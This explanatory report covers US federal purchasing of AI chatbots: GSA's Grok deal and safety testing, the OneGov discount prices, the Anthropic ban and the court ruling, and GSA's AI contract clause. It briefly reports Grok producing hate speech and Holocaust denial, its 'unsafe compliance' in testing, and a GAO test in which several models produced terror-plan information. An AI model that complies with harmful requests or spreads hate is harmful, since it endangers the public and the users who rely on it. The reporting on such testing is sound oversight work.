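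A GSA official told FedScoop that the safety team had by then analyzed Grok 3 and Grok 4, tried to reproduce the July problems and looked for their root cause. According to the subheading of *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*, the safety team found that Grok 4 met its guidelines. But the official said the team gave its results to the office of the chief data officer, a post Whitman also held, and that office made the decision. In July, Whitman had described the safety team as the judge. The official may have been speaking loosely, but it matters who decided, because the White House had already asked for Grok to be put back on the schedule. Gruenbaum's email concerned purchasing and does not show that anyone pressured the testers. The official did not mention any test of Grok 4 Fast, which GSA may have treated as part of the same family.

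### The objections

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, led the campaign against the deal using the administration's own rules. In July 2025, Trump had signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government," which requires the AI models that agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. In August, before GSA announced the deal, Public Citizen (2025) and its allies asked OMB to block Grok, arguing that the model's "tolerance for hate speech" and ideological bias violated that order. More than 30 groups signed the request. Most of them objected to many of Trump's policies, as Axios (2025) pointed out, so relying on an order against "woke" AI was a tactical choice, though the argument could still be right.

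The groups wrote again on October 29, complaining in Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025) that GSA had gone ahead despite their first letter. They wanted OMB to suspend Grok until someone had checked it against the order, and GSA to publish its assessment. Writing for Public Citizen, Branch made the legal case in more detail in *The US Government’s Use of Elon Musk’s Grok AI* (2025). Besides the order, Branch cited two OMB memos, which Branch read as telling agencies to stop using an AI system that cannot meet the government's standards. Branch listed Holocaust denial and climate misinformation among Grok's failures.

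The coalition's strongest support came from Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Senators asked him about Grok's antisemitic answers at a September hearing, and by Branch's account he agreed that this was "the type of behavior" the order was meant to prevent. That concession covers the posts but not quite the product GSA was selling, which could run with different instructions from the chatbot on X. FedScoop's *Advocacy groups escalate fight over Grok in government after OneGov deal* quotes exchanges in which Kratsios mostly restated the order, or said that a model would violate it "if" it was not truth-seeking or accurate.

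GSA had the test results to determine whether the government's version of Grok met the standard. In its August statement about treating companies equally, GSA was answering a different complaint, that it might be shutting xAI out. xAI sent FedScoop an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies," and GSA and OMB did not respond about the October letter before publication.

OMB issued detailed rules under the order in December, but they may not affect the Grok deal. Agencies have to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable," which Hickok (2026) calls "a massive loophole" in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*. Hickok, whose organization belonged to the coalition, also objects that the rules let suppliers evaluate themselves. In February 2026, Public Citizen (2026) and its allies sent a third letter, calling for agencies to stop using Grok altogether.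 By then they had added sexually exploitative images to the list of failures.

### Whether Grok joined USAi

The September deal did not put Grok on USAi. Fast Company's *Trump administration has yet to implement Elon Musk's Grok*, published after the deal, reported that GSA was holding the chatbot back because internal safety testing was still going on. Its evidence included GSA's code repository for USAi, which listed models from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic but none from xAI. This seems hard to reconcile with the official's statement that Grok 4 had already met the guidelines. Perhaps GSA set a higher standard for a model on its own platform than for one it only helped to sell.

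Five months after the deal, the testers were still unhappy with Grok. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) described an internal report that a GSA team had circulated to top officials. The team wrote that Grok's safety failures showed "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations" and were not confined to rare cases. Grok was too ready to do what users asked when nothing outside the model restrained it. The wording suggests that the team saw the problem without a protective system prompt, as in Whitman's first condition, though the published passages do not say exactly how it set up its tests. According to Futurism's summary of the Journal's reporting, the concerns reached Ed Forst, the head of GSA.

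The Journal's sources also said that officials had been told to put xAI's logo on USAi, although Grok was still unavailable to users there, largely because of the safety concerns. Gruenbaum replied that GSA had followed its established procedures and was determined "to keep it on schedule." If he meant the purchasing schedule, GSA was defending the sale of a model it was keeping off its own platform.

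Some xAI models probably did reach USAi later in 2026. The list of models that Nextgov/FCW published in April included xAI's, but a list of suppliers is weak evidence because the site had already displayed a logo without offering a matching model. GSA's USAi guide for programmers is better evidence. It describes a content filter for "OpenAI and xAI models," run by Microsoft's cloud service Azure, that looks for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. This suggests that xAI models were available through USAi's API, but it doesn't show whether employees could pick Grok in the ordinary chat window.

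The guide describes USAi's chat as having built-in guardrails and system prompts, while a team that builds on the API is "fully responsible for security and safety." An agency that connected Grok to its own software without adding protections would be relying on the Azure filter and Grok's own safeguards, which GSA's testers had found inadequate.

### How much agencies used it

Agencies seem to have made little use of Grok, even at 42 cents. In *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story*, published in May 2026, Reuters found that only three of the more than 400 entries that listed a supplier in the 2025 AI use case inventories involved xAI or Grok. OpenAI's technology appeared in 234 (counting Microsoft Copilot), Google's in 33 and Anthropic's Claude in 26.

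The three entries described limited tests or pilots at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Election Assistance Commission. Reuters also mentions people at OPM and the Department of Health and Human Services using Grok to write first drafts or social media posts, so the number of uses is probably a little higher than three. Many agencies left the supplier's name blank. The inventories cover 2025, and the Grok deal came only in late September, whereas Microsoft had years to sell its software to agencies. The inventories also leave out the Pentagon, which added Grok to its own AI platform in 2026, according to DefenseScoop.

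Still, the gap is very large, and Reuters reported similar evidence from 2026. The Department of Agriculture was sponsoring xAI's bid for FedRAMP approval for highly sensitive work, but three of the department's IT staff said they knew of no one there using Grok. A person familiar with the matter said xAI had lost a bid at the Department of Veterans Affairs in April because the chatbot did not meet the requirements. Low use does not prove that agencies were worried about safety. They may have been content with the tools they had, or thought other models worked better, as one Pentagon source told Reuters.

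### Whether GSA published its results

GSA does not appear to have published its test results for Grok or any other model. Officials told FedScoop at USAi's launch that agency administrators could view GSA's evaluations on the platform and compare models on cost, speed, usability and bias. FedScoop did not report whether these evaluations included the red-teaming results. The public has only the official's summary from September 2025 and the lines of the internal report that reached the Journal. In March 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Defense Department to summarize the concerns that GSA and the National Security Agency had raised about Grok, and to explain what the department had done about each (Warren, 2026).

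That same month, GSA announced a partnership with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would help GSA choose and interpret benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and test models on real federal work. The two agencies also promised guidelines and checklists for other agencies. The partnership could make GSA's testing more consistent, and clearer methods would at least let outsiders see what a pass means. But GSA did not commit in the announcement to releasing the results for any particular model.

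GAO published its own test in November 2026. It found that Grok, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all produced information that could help someone carry out a terrorist attack, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

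## The OneGov discount deals

Grok's $0.42 price was one of several nominal fees that GSA negotiated in 2025 under its OneGov program. Through OneGov, GSA agrees on one governmentwide price with each technology supplier so that agencies don't have to negotiate separately for the same product.

In a OneGov deal, the supplier first gets its product, often through a reseller, onto the Multiple Award Schedule, which GSA says had more than $52.5 billion in sales in fiscal year 2025. GSA then negotiates a price that any eligible agency can claim. After that, each agency has to place its own order, and its security officials decide whether staff may use the product and with what data. A OneGov announcement therefore doesn't mean that any particular employee can use the chatbot.

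### The first prices

In early August 2025 GSA added ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to the schedule, and a day later it announced its deal with OpenAI. Any participating executive branch agency could get a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to large organizations, for $1. GSA said OpenAI would also provide training and unlimited use of its advanced models for an additional 60 days.

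Anthropic soon matched the price and offered it to all three branches of government. GSA explained that Congress and the courts had to approve the arrangement themselves and order through their own contracts. Google charged less, at $0.47 per agency for a year of Gemini for Government.

Anthropic's original price was almost certainly $1 per agency. GSA's announcement used the words "$1 Per Agency," and the purchase guide from Carahsoft, the reseller that handled the offer, has "Price per organization." Later reports describe the price as $1 per user, at which a department with 50,000 users would pay $50,000. GSA's own OneGov page also lists Claude at "$1 per User." *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) cites that page for the extension and gives the same price. GSA may have mislabeled the offer, or changed the terms when it extended the deal in 2026.

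Carahsoft's guide also limits the $1 offer to Anthropic's Haiku and Sonnet models, a restriction missing from GSA's announcement. GSA promised agencies Anthropic's "frontier models," meaning its most advanced, but the guide's limit excluded Opus, the company's most capable line at the time.

### Security and data

The deals did not exempt anyone from FedRAMP. OpenAI and Anthropic had sought FedRAMP approval, but the process is often slow, so they reached agencies through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud platforms while they waited, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. GSA said Claude for Government could support work at FedRAMP's "High" level, which covers sensitive but unclassified information. GSA did not mention FedRAMP when it announced the OpenAI deal, so an agency that paid $1 for ChatGPT still had to work out what employees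 could safely type into it.

Cheap access probably put pressure on FedRAMP to authorize chatbots faster, since an agency that has ordered one will want to use it. But GSA talked about adoption, productivity and American leadership in AI, and did not give faster authorization as a purpose of either deal.

Even full authorization has weaknesses. Cloud companies pay the supposedly independent assessors who check their security claims. ProPublica reporter Dudley (2026) calls this a conflict of interest in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, and adds that the small office that runs these checks was an early target of DOGE.

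The main promise about data came from OpenAI, which said it did not train its models on what ChatGPT Enterprise customers entered and would apply the same rule to federal agencies, as FedScoop's *Federal agencies can buy ChatGPT for $1 through GSA deal* reported. This addresses one worry House Democrats had raised about DOGE and Grok. It does not cover where OpenAI stores the data, how long it keeps it or which of its contractors can see it.

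### A trial or a hook

GSA's best argument for the deals is that buying software is slow and agencies didn't yet know which AI tools they needed. Laura Stanton, acting head of GSA's buying arm, said agencies wanted to try new technologies "before committing to a lengthy acquisition," according to GSA. A $1 trial lets them rule out a chatbot that isn't useful at little cost.

If the chatbot is useful, staff will have built their routines around it by the end of the year, and the agency will have to pay whatever the company charges next or retrain everyone on something else. Bob O'Donnell of Technalysis Research presumed that the companies would "embed their services" in agencies' operations and eventually charge more, according to Briefly's *AI bigwigs bow to US gov't demands on pricing*. Dudley sees a precedent in the "free" security upgrades that technology companies gave the Biden administration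 after a series of cyberattacks.

Both sides can be right, because a trial is also a sales technique. Much depends on whether agencies know the next price before they come to rely on the product, and in this case they did not. All three deals were due to expire in September 2026. In August, FedScoop found no public plan for what would follow, and GSA did not answer its questions. FedScoop later reported that GSA official Birgit Smeltzer had said new offers and extensions were coming, without saying when.

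### Who took up the offers

The clearest rollout was at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which gave all of its staff access to Claude in December 2025 under the OneGov deal. But access doesn't reliably indicate how much people use a tool, as GSA's early logs for GSAi showed.

*Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (Alder, 2026) cites contract records showing that the Federal Communications Commission ordered Claude through Carahsoft in May and July 2026. Carahsoft had the exclusive right to sell the $1 offer, so these orders may well have fallen under it. The Department of Energy's top IT official told FedScoop that "everybody wants" Claude, but the department is a less useful example because it first bought Claude in 2024, before the deal existed.

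The most striking result for ChatGPT comes from its supplier. OpenAI says the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, part of HHS, cut reviews of health literature from several months to under 30 minutes, according to a Korean news report by 정 (2026), *오픈AI, 美 정부기관에 AI 모델 50% 할인 공급키로*. A time saving that large is possible if most of the work was searching and sorting. The published figure covers only time, and the faster reviews would be a real improvement only if they found the same studies and reached equally sound conclusions.

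### The ban on Anthropic

Agencies worried about losing a cheap price. In February 2026, those using Claude lost the product.

The Defense Department wanted Anthropic to drop conditions limiting military use of its models. Anthropic said the talks broke down over safeguards against mass surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could not agree "in good conscience." On February 27, the day after Amodei's statement, Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies that already relied on it six months to phase it out. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the same day for designating the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it.

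The government gave several reasons. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the government and of endangering the military. Hegseth presented the company as a national security risk. GSA's head, Ed Forst, spoke of "attempts to politicize work dedicated to America's national security." These statements reflect a serious argument that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use what they buy.

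GSA immediately removed Claude from USAi and the schedule, and ended the OneGov deal. HHS, which had rolled out Claude about two months earlier, told staff that it was disabling the tool but would keep their past conversations. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* listed other users that might be affected, including OPM, two national laboratories and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which had just used Claude to help plan a drive on Mars.

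Anthropic sued, and on March 26 Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California issued a preliminary injunction that paused the ban while the case continued. GSA then withdrew its February announcement and restored Claude to the schedule and to its own chatbot.

Lin issued the final decision on August 27, exactly six months after the ban. The judge accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier but found the wider measures "illegal and baseless." According to Alder (2026), *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, Lin held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it the notice that due process requires. Lin also found Hegseth's designation "arbitrary and capricious" because it had not followed the established process.

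The government hurt its case by discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, in sensitive settings while describing the company as a danger. Lin thought this was inconsistent with "a genuine fear" that Anthropic would sabotage its software. The administration had restricted exports of two Anthropic models in June over a different concern, that users might get around their safeguards, and lifted the restrictions a few weeks later after the two sides agreed on protections.

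Lin did reject Anthropic's separation-of-powers argument and its claims against certain agencies that had done nothing to carry out the ban or had taken only interim measures. The decision also doesn't require any agency to buy Claude.

The Justice Department did not immediately say whether it would appeal. A week later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic "is still a designated supply chain risk." Legal experts told Alder that Michael was probably referring to a second designation, made under a different law, which Anthropic is challenging in the federal appeals court in Washington. That case began alongside the California one and is not an appeal of Lin's ruling. In late October FedScoop described the fight with the Pentagon as ongoing.

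Anthropic recovered quickly elsewhere in government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in September that the company and the government were "in tune together." HHS, which had switched Claude off in February, later awarded Anthropic a sole-source contract, meaning one without competing bids. Critics of cheap trials had predicted this kind of follow-on purchase, although the award alone does not show that the trial led to it.

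### Paying for what agencies use

The flat fees began to disappear that autumn. On September 10, 2026, GSA announced that OpenAI would instead charge by usage, at half its usual price. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reported no platform fee or spending commitment. *GSA, OpenAI Reach OneGov Deal for Discounted ChatGPT Access* (Jamison, 2026) gives the term as 27 months, which runs from October 1, 2026 to the end of 2028. OpenAI also opened the offer to state, local and tribal governments.

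Anthropic extended its $1 offer to the end of October and then also switched, to a 40 percent discount with no minimum purchase, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. Google renewed its $0.47 deal instead. The offer expired on Sunday, November 15, and two days later GSA's website showed the same deal with a new end date, according to Will (2026) in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*. Neither Google nor GSA explained this extension, which was the second.

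| Supplier | First OneGov price | Price in late November 2026 | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency for a year | 50% off usage | December 31, 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 per agency for up to a year | 40% off usage | January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency for a year | $0.47 per agency | February 28, 2027 |

Suppose an agency's use of AI for a year would cost $2 million at list price. The agency would have paid $1 under the old deals, but would pay $1 million at 50 percent off or $1.2 million at 40 percent off.

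OpenAI could still cost more than Anthropic despite its larger discount, because each company sets its own list prices, which vary by model. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, and one model may produce far more tokens than another to finish the same job. In the example, Anthropic would be cheaper if its list price for the same work were below about $1.67 million, since 60 percent of that is $1.0 million. An agency would need to run the same tasks on both companies' models and compare the bills and the quality of the answers.

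According to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, the company also waives its normal license fee of $15 per user per month for governments. This saves an agency with 10,000 users $1.8 million a year, more than the token discount in the example.

The new pricing moves the risk to the agencies. The research firm Gartner warned that customers can't predict their costs because companies aren't open enough about how they count and bill tokens. Tracy Woo, an analyst at Forrester, pointed out that a small group of heavy users can run up much of the bill. A fixed discount doesn't prevent either problem, and it doesn't stop a company from raising the list price. OpenAI did give GSA some protection against such increases. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026) found that GSA's summary of the agreement includes a review after one year and "most-favored pricing," a term that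 normally entitles a buyer to the best price the seller gives any comparable customer.

### The $1.4 billion

GSA says OneGov has saved nearly $1.7 billion, including $1.4 billion on AI tools for about 3.5 million federal employees. The agency has not said what prices it compared the discounts with, and the size of the savings depends almost entirely on that comparison.

The total works out to $400 per employee. OpenAI's normal license fee is $180 a year, so GSA could reach $400 by counting two or three such licenses at list price for every federal employee, whether or not anyone used them. This is a guess at the method, and the 2025 list prices may have been higher, but such a calculation would explain why products discounted by nearly 100 percent account for more than 80 percent of OneGov's savings.

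A better baseline is what agencies would have spent without the deals. An agency that had planned to buy 5,000 licenses and got them for $1 saved the price of those licenses, but one that had planned to buy none saved nothing, though it may have gained a useful tool. OpenAI says that more than a million government employees have ChatGPT through the existing agreements. At $180 each, the savings would be about $180 million, and even that assumes the agencies would have paid full price for every license.

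The $1.4 billion is therefore best read as the size of the discounts, not as money left in agencies' budgets. Better numbers may come, because the new agreement requires OpenAI to give GSA data on use and savings. Because those figures will come from OpenAI, GSA would still have to choose a sensible baseline and publish it.

### The AI contract clause

GSA has also tried to put the rules on government data into contracts, so that agencies don't have to rely on each company's promises. After two drafts and more than 75 comments on the second, it issued an AI clause at the end of September 2026 as a "class deviation," which lets an agency apply a new rule before it finishes the formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately and had to include it in new contracts starting October 19. Adding it to existing contracts is optional.

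*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that the clause's main requirements apply to whoever handles government data, including subcontractors. Companies that provide hosting, support or security may have access only as far as their work requires. The clause also covers "government usage context," meaning information that results from the government's use of the AI and shows how the government works. For example, a list of the questions an agency's lawyers asked a chatbot in one week could reveal an investigation even if no single question did.

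A supplier must also report within seven days any material change that weakens a model's safeguards or makes its answers markedly more biased or less truthful. An edit like the one behind Grok's "MechaHitler" posts would seem to require a report if it affected a government product. The government may run its own automated tests and stop using a model at any time.

Suppliers had objected strongly to the June draft. Nvidia argued that the draft would burden developers who publish open models but never receive government data, and so shut those models out of federal contracts. Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, complained that it would be responsible for systems it did not control. According to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026), Palantir also denied that GSA had the authority to make such a rule and asked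 the agency to withdraw it entirely. A contractors' coalition said its members could not guarantee a model's neutrality or stop AI companies from having people review content.

GSA conceded much of this. It addressed much of Nvidia's complaint by tying the subcontractors' duties to data. It also exempted fully open models from the requirement to pass on its rules about foreign control, but not models whose developers publish only the weights, the numbers that training produces. GSA did less to address Palantir's complaint, because the main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause and must use its "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors.

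GSA also removed most of the language about "unbiased AI principles," which had come from Trump's order against "woke" AI. Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) takes its title from the reaction of Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, who welcomed the change. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was less relieved because the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content." McSherry worried that officials could use that vague phrase to reject a supplier whose model gave answers they disliked.
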